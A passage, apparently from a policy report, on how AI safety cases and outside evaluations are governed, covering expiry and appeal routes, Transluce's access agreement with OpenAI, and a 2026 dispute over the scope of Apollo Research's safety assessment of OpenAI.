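| Expiry | Partial: Anthropic replaces its risk reports every three to six months, but individual assumptions have no expiry dates |
| Reopening | Partial: OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause when a new problem undermines a safety case |
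| Appeal | Only within the company's own governance |

OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice when it published them in September, so there is little evidence yet about how well its dissent reports work. Much of the other evidence comes from pilots that a company could end or decline to repeat.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest appeal route. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance, so nobody outside OpenAI makes the final decision.

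In December, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of an outside safety assessment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a four-month project covering training, evaluations and internal use. Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

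The public can't tell from these statements who is right about what OpenAI agreed to. It knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. An outside appeal body could have read the agreement and ruled on it within days. For that to work, the developer and the evaluator would have to agree in writing, before the review began, on its scope, the minimum access and the appeal body.
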